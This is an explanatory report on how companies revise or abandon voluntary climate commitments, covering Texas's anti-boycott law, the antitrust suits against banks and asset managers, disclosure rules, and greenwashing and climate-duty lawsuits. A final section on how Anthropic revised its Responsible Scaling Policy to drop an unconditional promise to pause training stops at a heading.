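In June 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 13, which bars state bodies from investing in or contracting with companies that "boycott" the fossil fuel industry. Boycotting includes refusing to deal with energy companies and "taking any action that is intended to penalize" them without an ordinary business purpose. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026), described how the law works. The comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, keeps a list of financial companies that boycott energy, and can ask a company to confirm in writing that it does not. If the company doesn't reply within 60 days, the law presumes that it is boycotting. A listed company gets a 90-day warning, after which five public pension systems and the state's school fund must generally sell its securities.

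Companies with ten or more full-time employees must also promise not to boycott energy companies before they can win a public contract worth more than $100,000. For a large bank, this was probably the greater threat, because banks earn fees by underwriting the bonds of states, cities and school districts. In 2023 Texas was the biggest US market for these bonds, according to The Bond Buyer's *Texas launches new review of big banks over energy policies* (2023). The Swiss bank UBS was already on the comptroller's list and had lost Texas bond business.

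The state attorney general, Ken Paxton, had more direct power over the banks. His office approves most public bond offerings in Texas before they can close, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas AG After Leaving NZBA*. In October 2023 the office began reviewing whether ten financial companies were breaking SB 13 by belonging to net-zero alliances. The companies included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo, Barclays and the capital markets arm of Royal Bank of Canada. JPMorgan replied that it didn't boycott its energy clients and made its own business decisions.

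Paxton closed the review of Wells Fargo in December 2024, the month it left the alliance. The reviews of Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan ended in January 2025, within weeks of their exits. The Texas Attorney General's Office gave the exits as the reason and did not mention any change in the banks' lending. A bank could therefore end the review by giving the alliance a week's notice, even if it kept all its climate targets. (Bank of America and JPMorgan remained under a separate review of their firearms policies.)

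The comptroller took a similar approach, saying publicly that companies could get off the list by leaving associations that promote sustainable investing. Texas also blacklisted BlackRock, but removed it in the summer of 2025. In May 2026, BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, appeared with the governor to announce a $30 million gift for training electricians (Bernd 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*).

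#### Is joining an alliance speech or business?

The American Sustainable Business Council, which had two blacklisted members, challenged SB 13 in 2024, and the district court struck the law down in February 2026. The court ruled that the law's phrase "any action" could cover speaking about the risks of fossil fuels or joining a like-minded organization, both of which the US Constitution protects. It also found the law too vague to follow. The comptroller had blacklisted companies that gave ordinary business reasons for their decisions, without explaining why those reasons were inadequate.

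The ruling stopped Texas from enforcing SB 13 for less than four months. On 29 May 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit suspended the ruling while the state appeals (*American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar*, 2026). The one-sentence order gives no reasons. Judge James Ho added that SB 13 is "about spending, not speech", since a state may choose where to put public money and an investment decision does not in itself express a view. The other two judges on the panel, both Democratic appointees, did not join his opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026).

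Ho's argument works well for a bank that refuses to lend to an oil company, but less well for the October 2023 review, which singled out banks because they belonged to an organization. Texas may also change its position, because it elected a new governor and attorney general in November 2026. Both have promised more regulation of industry, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

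### The investigation of Wells Fargo

Leaving the alliance did not satisfy every official. A coalition of 18 state attorneys general, led by Tennessee's, was investigating whether the six biggest US banks had broken antitrust or consumer protection law by adopting net-zero policies and restricting finance. Texas, a member of the coalition, closed its own review of Wells Fargo in December 2024, but the joint investigation continued.

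The coalition ended its investigation of Wells Fargo only after the bank announced in February 2025 that it was dropping its targets for financed emissions. *Attorney General Griffin Announces End of Investigation*, a release from the Arkansas Attorney General's Office, attributes the decision to the bank's "recent assurances that they are ending improper net-zero emissions policies". The office also warned that the states would reopen the case if Wells Fargo reversed course. The other five banks, which had left the alliance but had not publicly dropped their goals, remained under investigation. In a statement quoted by ESG Dive, Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti told them to follow Wells Fargo's example.

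The warning gives the states some continuing influence over Wells Fargo's climate policy. If the bank restored its 2030 targets, it would risk a new investigation by 18 states. No official made a comparable threat against a bank that dropped its targets.

### The antitrust argument

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they supply, because a joint restriction can raise prices. The argument against the banking alliance is that rival banks agreed to limit credit to fossil fuel companies, which then could not get better terms from another bank. The states' main lawsuit applies this argument to coal. It alleges that the asset managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, which hold large stakes in competing coal producers, together pressed all of those producers to cut output.

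BlackRock replied that the idea of investing in companies to harm them "defies common sense". But coal companies could gain by all cutting output. Suppose the companies in a market sell 100 million tons a year at a profit of $10 a ton, or $1 billion. If they all cut output by 20% and their profit rises to $15 a ton, they earn $1.2 billion. A company that cut alone would mostly lose sales to its rivals, but an investor with shares in all of them would benefit if they all cut.

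BlackRock's better reply, made in a September 2025 court filing, is that coal production fell because demand from power plants fell. Prices offer a partial test, because falling demand normally lowers prices along with output, while a joint restriction on output raises them. The states allege that prices rose in some markets between 2019 and 2022, which helps their case. But energy prices rose worldwide near the end of that period, after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so higher coal prices alone don't prove a conspiracy.

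There is also a dispute over what counts as an agreement. Investors can join the same initiative because each is worried about climate risk, and they can ask companies for information without asking them to produce less. At a hearing in June 2025, the judge in the coal case asked whether pressure for more detailed climate disclosures was enough to support the lawsuit.

The argument looks weaker still for banks. Each bank chose its own targets, and Sastry and colleagues found no extra cut in lending by the alliance's euro-area members. An agreement that hardly changed lending can't have harmed borrowers much. However, US law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever their effect, so a bank's lawyers could not rely on that finding alone.

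### Texas v. BlackRock

Texas and ten other states filed the coal lawsuit on 27 November 2024. They called membership of the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative and Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses large emitters to cut emissions, "substantial evidence of a horizontal agreement", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. In May 2025 the US government and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, filed a statement in the case that Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* describes as supporting the states.

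On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle allowed the federal antitrust claims to go ahead. He cited the firms' public commitments, their votes against coal company directors over poor climate disclosure, and their joining a climate initiative at about the same time. He also counted their "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a sign that they might have acted together. The court had to assume at this stage that the states' allegations were true, as ESG Dive noted, so the states still have to prove them. State Street called the states' argument a "new and dangerous antitrust theory" (ThinkAdvisor, 2025).

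Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and accepted a set of "Passivity Commitments" for five years, which apply to its US funds:

- It will not urge any company to take a particular course of action to reduce carbon emissions.
- It will not threaten to sell shares in order to influence a company.
- It will leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, and will not join any organization that requires climate commitments from its members.

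Vanguard, one of the world's largest shareholders, has promised not to ask a company to restore an emissions target, at least on behalf of its US funds. This could affect how companies revise their targets. When BP weakened its climate plan, investors such as Legal & General's asset manager objected.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In spring 2026 they asked the court to remove claims based on higher electricity bills that consumers allegedly paid, arguing that too many other markets and companies stand between their investments and those bills. The states opposed the request. The latest reported filing, from May 2026, concerns this dispute.

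Michigan used antitrust law for the opposite purpose, with less success. It accused oil companies of conspiring for decades to delay the move to renewable energy. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2026, ruling that the allegations did not amount to valid antitrust claims, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit*.

### What US companies must disclose

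The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted rules in March 2024 that would have required companies with material climate targets to describe their progress every year. A company covered by the rules could not then have dropped a target from its reports without explanation.

The SEC's climate rules never took effect. The agency suspended them in April 2024 while opponents challenged them in court, and in March 2025, under new leadership, it voted to stop defending them. It still wanted the appeals court to decide the case, but that September the court refused and said the SEC was responsible for deciding whether to rescind, change or defend the rules (Bloomberg Law, *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them*, 2025).

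On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules entirely, calling them "a dramatic overreach" of its legal authority and unsound policy (SEC, 2026). Public pension managers objected that the rules would provide information they can't always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). The comment period closed on 3 August, and the SEC has not announced a final decision. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that investors or campaign groups could challenge a rescission in court.

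Without the SEC's climate disclosure rules, US companies must still disclose climate matters that are material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and must not mislead investors, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). These duties probably apply to an oil company that changes its whole strategy, but it is much less clear that they apply to a manufacturer that quietly drops a 2030 target. The manufacturer could argue that investors don't consider its target important, since share prices didn't react when companies missed their 2020 targets.

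Shareholders may also find it harder to ask about a dropped target. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) reported in October on a planned change to the rules on shareholder proposals. These proposals aren't binding, but they can put pressure on a company.

### What European companies must disclose

The EU still requires companies to report on their climate targets, but the requirement now covers fewer companies. Its original sustainability reporting standards require companies to disclose changes to their targets and to how they measure them. An amending law, Omnibus I, took effect on 18 March 2026 and limited the reporting duty for EU companies to those with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, according to DLA Piper's *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force* (2026). The law gave the European Commission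 until 18 September 2026 to revise the standards.

The EU cut its due diligence law more deeply. The law would have required large companies to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan, but Omnibus I deleted that duty. As the law firm Linklaters explained, a company that has a plan must still disclose it under the reporting law, but it can choose not to have one. The rest of the due diligence law now covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, which have until July 2029 to comply. National authorities will be able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), but not for abandoning a transition plan.

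A 2024 EU directive made consumer law on green claims stricter. From 27 September 2026, companies may advertise a future environmental goal to consumers only if they have a detailed and realistic plan that an independent expert regularly checks. A company can comply by writing such a plan or by no longer advertising the goal.

### The UK and Canada

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects listed companies to report their climate targets and performance against them, or explain why they haven't. Since May 2024 it has also required financial firms' sustainability claims about their products and services to be fair, clear and not misleading. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of global turnover for misleading consumers. None of these rules requires a company to keep a target. The best-known UK ruling on a bank's climate claims came from the advertising industry's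 own regulator in 2022. It concerned HSBC posters that promoted the bank's green finance but left out its financing of polluters.

Canada went further in June 2024, when it amended its Competition Act to require companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". The amendments also allowed private parties to bring cases. Companies complained that they didn't know which methods qualified. In its November 2025 budget, the federal government proposed to remove the reference to international methodology and the ability of private parties to bring greenwashing cases, but to keep the general requirement for substantiation. Canada's securities regulators had already paused their work on mandatory climate reporting in April 2025.

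In April 2025, Royal Bank of Canada dropped its goal of providing C$500 billion in sustainable finance, citing the Competition Act's new greenwashing rules. Such rules punish false or unsupported statements, so they can encourage a company to withdraw a target it can't support. New York's attorney general sued the US business of the meat company JBS in 2024 for advertising net zero by 2040 without a viable plan, and settled for $1.1 million in 2025. JBS scrapped the goal the next year, though the lawsuit may not have been the reason.

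Banking supervisors are concerned instead with whether climate change could cause a bank to lose money. In 2025 the European Central Bank penalized the Spanish bank ABANCA for being late to assess its climate risks. A bank can assess those risks properly and still drop its 2030 target.

### How far does official pressure explain the exits?

The timing of the US exits suggests pressure from officials mattered. Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance nine days after Texas and its allies filed the coal lawsuit and a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The other five big banks left before the inauguration. According to Banking Dive, the banks gave no explicit reason for leaving, but all six had faced investigations by Republican officials.

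Texas's boycott law alone can't explain when the banks left. It was already more than three years old, and the banks under review had stayed in the alliance for 14 months after Paxton opened the reviews. Citigroup had stopped underwriting Texas municipal bonds by October 2023 because of a separate law on firearms, so it had less of this business to lose than its rivals, yet it left in the same month as Wells Fargo. The lawsuit and the election probably mattered more, because they made membership riskier for all six banks at once.

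Some of the foreign banks that left were also under pressure from Texas, so their exits don't clearly point to other causes. Paxton's review included Barclays and Royal Bank of Canada, and UBS was on the comptroller's list. But UBS stayed in the alliance for at least 22 months after Texas listed it, and Barclays stayed for 22 months after the review began. Neither left until August 2025, and Barclays blamed the loss of other members.

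Canadian bankers also gave business reasons. Shortly before his bank left, Royal Bank of Canada's chief executive, Dave McKay, questioned whether an organization with rules on "what you can and can't do and how you report" was the right mechanism. Darryl White, who runs Bank of Montreal, stressed the bank's commitment to its existing energy customers. Both said that leaving would not mean giving up on climate goals. These reasons are plausible, but they don't explain why the banks left in January 2025, because the alliance's rules and the banks' energy customers had been there for years.

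Texas closed its reviews when banks left the alliance, and all the US banks it was reviewing left. The coalition also wanted banks to drop their targets, but only Wells Fargo had done so when the coalition closed its case. If the banks had mainly wanted to escape their climate goals, more of them would probably have dropped the goals at the same time. Most gave up only their membership, which exposed them to antitrust claims, and they lost little by leaving.

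Three smaller US banks were still members in January 2025, after the big six had left: Amalgamated Bank, Climate First Bank and Areti Bank. Paxton had not named any of them as a target of the 2023 review. Amalgamated and Climate First also market themselves to customers who care about the environment, so they had a business reason to stay.

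## Can a court hold a company to a climate pledge?

No court in the main cases so far has ordered a company to keep a voluntary climate target simply because it had promised to. A pledge is rarely a contract, since the company makes it to the public and receives nothing specific in return. Claimants have therefore relied on three other arguments.

| Claim | Main case | Does it reach a later decision to weaken a target? |
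|---|---|---|
| The pledge was misleading when made | *ACCR v Santos*, Australia | Usually not, unless the company hides the change |
| The company must cut emissions whatever it pledged | *Milieudefensie v Shell*, Netherlands | Yes, if the weaker target breaches the duty, but no court order currently sets a level for Shell |
| The directors breached their duties by having a weak plan | *ClientEarth v Shell*, England | Only if no reasonable board could have made the decision |

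### The claim against Santos

Santos, a large Australian gas producer, told investors on 1 December 2020 that it would cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 26–30% by 2030 and bring them to net zero by 2040. Its chief executive, Kevin Gallagher, called the plan "realistic, doable". Two company reports repeated the targets the following February.

The advocacy group ACCR, which owned shares in Santos, sued the company in August 2021. It argued that Santos had misled investors in three ways:

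- It called natural gas "clean energy", although producing and burning gas releases large amounts of greenhouse gases.
- It said it could deliver "zero-emissions" hydrogen, although it planned to make the hydrogen from natural gas, which also causes emissions.
- It presented its targets as credible, although they relied on speculative assumptions and left out emissions from making hydrogen and from new oil and gas projects after 2025.

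The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR) asked the Federal Court of Australia for declarations that Santos had broken the law and for an injunction, but not for damages. In February 2026 the court dismissed every claim and ordered ACCR to pay Santos's costs (*Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility v Santos Limited*, 2026). *ACCR v Santos* (Turnbull, Button and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision as the first Australian ruling on a private greenwashing suit against an Australian company.

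### The reasonable-grounds test

Nobody can check in 2020 whether a company will keep a promise about 2040, so Australian courts ask whether the company had reasonable grounds for the promise when it made it. A court first works out what an ordinary, reasonable member of the audience would have understood the statement to mean. If the statement was about the future, the company must produce evidence of its grounds, or the law presumes it had none. The court then asks whether the facts the company had at the time would have given a reasonable person a basis for the statement.

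A company therefore misleads people if it picks a target without any basis, even if it sincerely believes in the target or eventually reaches it. If it studied its plan carefully and failed because a technology stayed too expensive, it has not misled anyone.

Santos argued that by setting a target it had stated only a present intention to pursue it. Justice Markovic held instead that the targets were statements about the future. This made little difference to the result, because Santos accepted that its targets implied reasonable grounds. But Bednall (2026), in *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*, calls the finding crucial for companies that must now publish climate reports. The judge accepted a target twenty years away, although Bednall notes that Australia's corporate regulator considers financial forecasts more than two years ahead unlikely to have a reasonable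 basis.

### Why every claim failed

The judge accepted such a distant target partly because she thought investors would not read it as a guarantee. In her view, a plan is "realistic" if it can be achieved, even if success is not certain. She reasoned that investors in an oil and gas company would know that a long-term target depends on future markets, technology and regulation, and would expect the plan for reaching it to change.

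The closest dispute over the numbers was about Santos's baseline. Santos assumed that, without the planned reductions, its emissions would rise to 5.9 million tonnes a year by 2025 and stay there until 2040. It planned to hold production at 120 million barrels of oil equivalent a year. But internal forecasts, adjusted for the company's other assumptions, showed its existing and major planned projects emitting 5.9 million tonnes in 2030 while producing only about 104 million barrels. ACCR argued that, for the baseline to be right, the other 16 million barrels would have to be produced without emissions.

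Gallagher had ordered the level figures himself in August 2020, shortly before a board meeting. An employee who worked on the slides told a colleague that the emissions figures had "effectively no basis". Gallagher did not give evidence at the trial.

Justice Markovic still found the assumption reasonable because Santos could choose to develop cleaner fields. Its growth options emitted about 27,000 to 36,000 tonnes per million barrels, compared with 52,000 to 55,000 for existing projects. Another 16 million barrels from those options would add roughly 0.4 to 0.6 million tonnes, so on ACCR's figures Santos would also have had to replace some of its dirtier production. The judge accepted that senior executives could make such choices and did not have to follow forecasts that other teams updated once a year.

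This applies the test fairly leniently. Santos needed only evidence that it had the means and the intention to keep its emissions flat, not a worked-out plan for doing so.

The other claims failed mostly because of how the judge thought investors would understand them. Turnbull and colleagues explain that, in the judge's view, investors would take "clean" to mean cleaner than higher-emission fuels. They would take "zero-emissions" hydrogen to mean hydrogen made from natural gas with most of the carbon dioxide captured and the rest offset, because the industry used the term that way. Two experts had calculated that making hydrogen for Santos's own use would add at least 80,000 tonnes of emissions a year, against a planned saving of 434,000 tonnes. The judge gave this little weight because Santos had not yet chosen a plant design and intended to offset what it could not capture.

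ACCR also complained that Santos spoke of "reductions" while relying heavily on carbon credits. But Santos had said in one of its reports that the 2030 cut would come partly from offsets, and the judge thought no reasonable investor would read "net zero" as a promise of no emissions.

ACCR appealed in March, arguing that the judgment set the standard "well below market and investor expectations" and left investors to examine the assumptions behind each claim (ACCR, 2026). On 26 August the two sides agreed to drop the appeal, which ACCR called a "pragmatic" decision. The ruling therefore stands, but no higher court has reviewed it.

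### What if Santos had weakened its targets later?

The case did not involve a weakened target, but the same test would largely decide one that did. A court judges the statement by the grounds the company had when it made it, so a company that had good grounds in 2020 and openly changes its mind in 2025 has not made the original statement misleading.

A company that secretly changes its mind about a target is in a weaker position. Each time it repeats the old target, it makes a new statement, which must have reasonable grounds on that date. The judgment quotes an earlier ruling that a company's later conduct may show it "no longer has reasonable grounds for maintaining the representation". If a board decides in March to abandon a target and the company's annual report still presents it as active in April, investors could have a good claim.

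A company's silence about dropping a target is harder to challenge. Under Australian law, silence can be misleading if the circumstances lead people to expect disclosure, and Justice Markovic found that investors would expect Santos to report changes to its objectives in later climate and annual reports. That finding could help someone sue over an unannounced change, but they would first have to notice that the target was missing.

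### Why TotalEnergies lost in Paris

On 23 October 2025 a Paris civil court reached a different result, ruling against TotalEnergies in a case that Greenpeace France, Les Amis de la Terre France and Notre Affaire à Tous had brought in March 2022. The court found that the company's messages were likely to mislead French consumers about "the scope of the group's environmental commitments", according to B2B News' *Paris Court holds TotalEnergies liable for greenwashing* (2025). The messages promoted the company's ambition of carbon neutrality by 2050 and its role in the energy transition while it continued to expand oil and gas production.

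The two courts applied different laws to statements made to different audiences. The French case relied on a ban on misleading commercial practices, which protects consumers. A household choosing an energy supplier is unlikely to read a climate report or know what an oil company assumes about future markets. Santos addressed its statements to investors, and the judge assumed that these investors understood the uncertainty and had read at least one of the company's documents. The same vague claim can therefore be acceptable in a presentation to investors but misleading in an advertisement.

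The facts differed too. ACCR mainly attacked the assumptions behind Santos's plan for its own emissions, and Santos could defend them with years of internal work. The French groups attacked the overall impression TotalEnergies gave consumers of its business, and internal studies would not have corrected that impression.

Neither case could have forced a company to keep its target, because the usual remedy for a misleading message is to stop publishing it.

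### Does a company have to cut emissions anyway?

A claim based on existing law could limit a company's retreat more effectively than one based on its pledge. If the law already requires a certain emissions cut, the company can't escape it by lowering its own target.

The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell, and in May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered the company to cut its group's emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The order covered Scope 1, 2 and 3, but Shell only had to make its best efforts on its customers' emissions. The judges based the order on a general duty of care in Dutch law, which they interpreted in light of human rights and climate science, and not on anything Shell had promised.

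The order applied while Shell appealed, but Shell still weakened its own 2030 target in March 2024. That did not in itself breach the order, which concerned emissions in 2030, but it shows that even a binding duty may not stop a company from revising its published goals.

In November 2024 the appeal court cancelled the order. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but refused to set a figure, giving different reasons for different scopes of emissions.

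For Scope 3, the appeal judges found too little scientific agreement on how much a single oil and gas company must cut. A global average cut of 45% doesn't directly determine each company's duty. If Shell sells gas to a customer that previously burned coal, for example, Shell's Scope 3 emissions rise while total emissions may fall. The judges also doubted that an order would help, because Shell could comply by reselling less of other companies' fuel, and competitors could take over those sales.

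For Scope 1 and 2 emissions, the appeal court saw no sign that Shell was about to breach its duty. Shell planned to halve these emissions by 2030 from their 2016 level and had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023. Shell's voluntary target helped its defence. If Shell later dropped that target, claimants could argue that a breach had become likely, so a pledge can matter as evidence even when nobody can enforce it.

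Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. An Advocate General normally gives that court a non-binding opinion before it rules. *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in October, and judgment may not come until mid-2027. The Supreme Court reviews the law and does not re-examine the facts, so even if Milieudefensie wins, another court may have to decide on a percentage.

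#### A duty to have a plan

France has a more specific law, the Duty of Vigilance Law, which requires large companies to publish a plan that identifies serious risks to human rights and the environment and sets out measures against them. TotalEnergies' plan covered its Scope 1 and 2 emissions but left out Scope 3. On 25 June 2026 the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) gave the company six months to add its Scope 3 emissions and measures to address them.

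The court refused to order a cut in oil and gas production or a specific cut in emissions. TotalEnergies (2026) welcomed this, quoting the ruling's statement that "it is not for the Court to set the target". Columbia Law School's *Recognizing Scope 3, Reserving the Remedy* (2026) compares the decision with the Dutch appeal ruling because both courts recognized a duty and let the company decide how to meet it.

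The French law may still cover a retreat that the other claims would not. TotalEnergies can drop a voluntary transition plan, but it must keep a vigilance plan, and a court may review its contents, though it is unclear how closely. The case returns to court on 21 January 2027, and Columbia Law School sees two possibilities. The judges might only check that the new measures meet the terms of the statute. Or they might find that they can't judge whether the measures are adequate without comparing them with recognized climate pathways, which would bring them close to setting a target after all.

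Governments can also block such lawsuits. New Zealand's government has decided to legislate against civil claims that seek to hold companies responsible for climate harm, before one could go to trial there.

### Can shareholders sue the directors?

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity with 27 Shell shares, tried to sue Shell's directors in England in 2023. It argued that they had breached their duties to promote the company's success and to act with reasonable care, because their climate strategy was too weak and would harm the company. Directors owe these duties to the company, so ClientEarth had to bring a derivative claim, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. To get the court's permission for such a claim, the shareholder must first show a case that would succeed if nobody answered it.

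The High Court refused permission in May 2023 and again in July after a hearing, for several reasons:

- Directors have to weigh climate risk against many other considerations, and courts leave that judgment to them unless no reasonable director could have reached it. ClientEarth's evidence did not show that Shell's board had gone that far, partly because there was no generally accepted way for Shell to reach its targets.
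- ClientEarth wanted the judge to recognize more specific climate duties, such as giving climate risk appropriate weight. The judge found these too vague, and thought they would interfere with the directors' own judgment.
- The order that ClientEarth requested was too imprecise to enforce.
- Large majorities of shareholders had supported Shell's strategy in advisory votes. The judge also inferred from ClientEarth's tiny holding that its real aim was to advance its own policy agenda.

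The Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal that November.

Shareholders could in principle bring a derivative claim to challenge a board's decision to weaken a target. But the judge would ask whether the directors could reasonably believe that the change was good for the company, and a board under pressure over its profits will usually be able to show that they could. The directors' duty could even require them to reconsider a target if they come to believe it is harming the company.

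The ruling also gives advisory climate votes some legal value, because a board that wins one can use the result against a shareholder who later asks to sue. BP's directors had no such result for the strategy they adopted in 2025.

### What this means for wording a pledge

The reasonable-grounds test applies to the statement a company actually made, including its qualifications. A cautious pledge therefore needs less evidence than a firm one. Suppose a company is choosing between three versions of a promise:

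| Wording | What the company must be able to support | What outsiders can check later |
|---|---|---|
| "We will cut emissions by 30% by 2030" | That it can expect to make the cut | Whether it made the cut |
| "We will cut emissions by 30% by 2030 if the planned power line opens by 2028" | That it can expect to make the cut if the line opens | Whether the line opened and, if so, whether the company made the cut |
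| "We aspire to lead the energy transition" | Very little | Almost nothing |

A company that only wants to avoid being sued would choose the third version, which is the least useful to everyone else. The second also lowers the company's legal risk, but it tells readers in advance what would justify a retreat. If the power line opens on time and the company drops the target anyway, it will need another explanation. "Subject to market conditions" would not limit the company's excuses in this way, because market conditions always change.

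There is a good argument that the test improves pledges overall, because a company that has to prove its grounds takes a risk by announcing a number without evidence to support it. Eco-Business' *The real lesson from Australia's first major greenwashing case* makes this point, attributing Santos's win to its ability to show that its targets were reasonable. Santos had worked on its climate strategy since 2016 and could call the people who had prepared the figures as witnesses. In *Australian court dismisses Santos greenwashing case* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance advises companies to test their assumptions with experts and record their reasoning. Such records could also help a court decide whether a company had a reason to change its target or had never had a basis for it.

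The test probably deters companies from making pledges they have done no work to support, at least if they take legal advice. It is less likely to deter pledges based on optimistic assumptions, since the judge accepted Santos's baseline. Deterrence also depends on someone being willing to sue. ACCR waited four and a half years for a judgment and then faced an order to pay Santos's costs, which Turnbull and colleagues suggest could affect how many groups bring similar cases.

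## How have AI developers changed their safety frameworks?

Like BP and Shell, several AI developers have weakened commitments they wrote themselves, and their own accounts of the revisions left out many of the changes. The most disputed change came in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

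### What the promise to pause required

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards they required. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes this clause and traces what happened to it.

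Anthropic softened the promise in October 2024 with Version 2.0. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures. Anthropic said in its changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

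The next versions of Anthropic's policy kept a narrower pause commitment. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had a model that needed this standard and had not yet met it, the company could not train another model that was equally or more capable. It would monitor each new model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and pause training if the model became as capable as the existing one. The policy also provided for deleting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

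Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would treat a model as having crossed a capability threshold unless tests showed it was well below that threshold. One such threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The promise would have mattered more at ASL-4 and above, where the safeguards are much harder to build, but Anthropic had left those levels largely undefined.

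### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. The company's own plans include promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments".

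Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that pass a threshold for automating AI research. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), works as follows:

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
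| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Yes, until its own safeguards are as good as theirs |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No |
| Not enough evidence to tell | No |

Anthropic designed the rewrite for the third situation, which is probably the most likely. In that situation, the company would still have to publish its reasoning. If it justified going ahead mainly by arguing that other developers' models pose the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps choose the directors) would both have to approve the Risk Report.

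Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and will then have to use its judgment (fourth row). Under version 2.2, uncertainty about a model led to stricter safeguards, but now no commitment to delay applies when Anthropic is uncertain about its rivals.

### Who must approve a change

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Shareholders, employees and outsiders have no vote. This is closer to how BP and Shell changed their targets than to the process at the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, where members voted on changes.

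Anthropic must publish each new version of its safety framework by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It must also record the differences in a changelog.

The trust has more power over some decisions made under the policy than over the policy itself. For example, the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports needs the trust's approval, but the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy. Under these rules, the board could remove the trust's approval rights even if the trust objected, though the trust's role in choosing directors makes that less likely.

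### How Anthropic announced the change

Anthropic (2026) published a long post on the day version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect. The post described what had and had not worked under the old policy, and said the new one aimed for "more realistic unilateral commitments". Readers could tell that the company was loosening its promises and why, but the post never used the word "pause". The policy's introduction is clearer about pausing, because it explains why a developer that paused alone might make the world less safe.

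The two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0 describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and directs readers to the post. On its page of current and past versions, Anthropic (2026) offers a redline, a copy with every change marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, perhaps because a redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read. Anyone who wanted to know exactly what had been removed had to compare the old and new versions.

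Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, and version 3.4 is the latest:

| Version | Effective in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
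| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the automated-research threshold; no longer required unredacted Risk Reports to go to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees; required Anthropic to disclose redactions |

Anthropic documented these smaller revisions better than the large one. The changelog for version 3.4 lists and explains five changes, including the one that reduces what employees can see. The company also keeps the old wording of Roadmap goals that it has completed or meaningfully modified. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* still shows a goal on testing safeguards with its original target date of January 2027, and notes that the company met it in October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on changes to the policy. HSBC, by contrast, edited its climate target on a web page.

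### The case for dropping the promise

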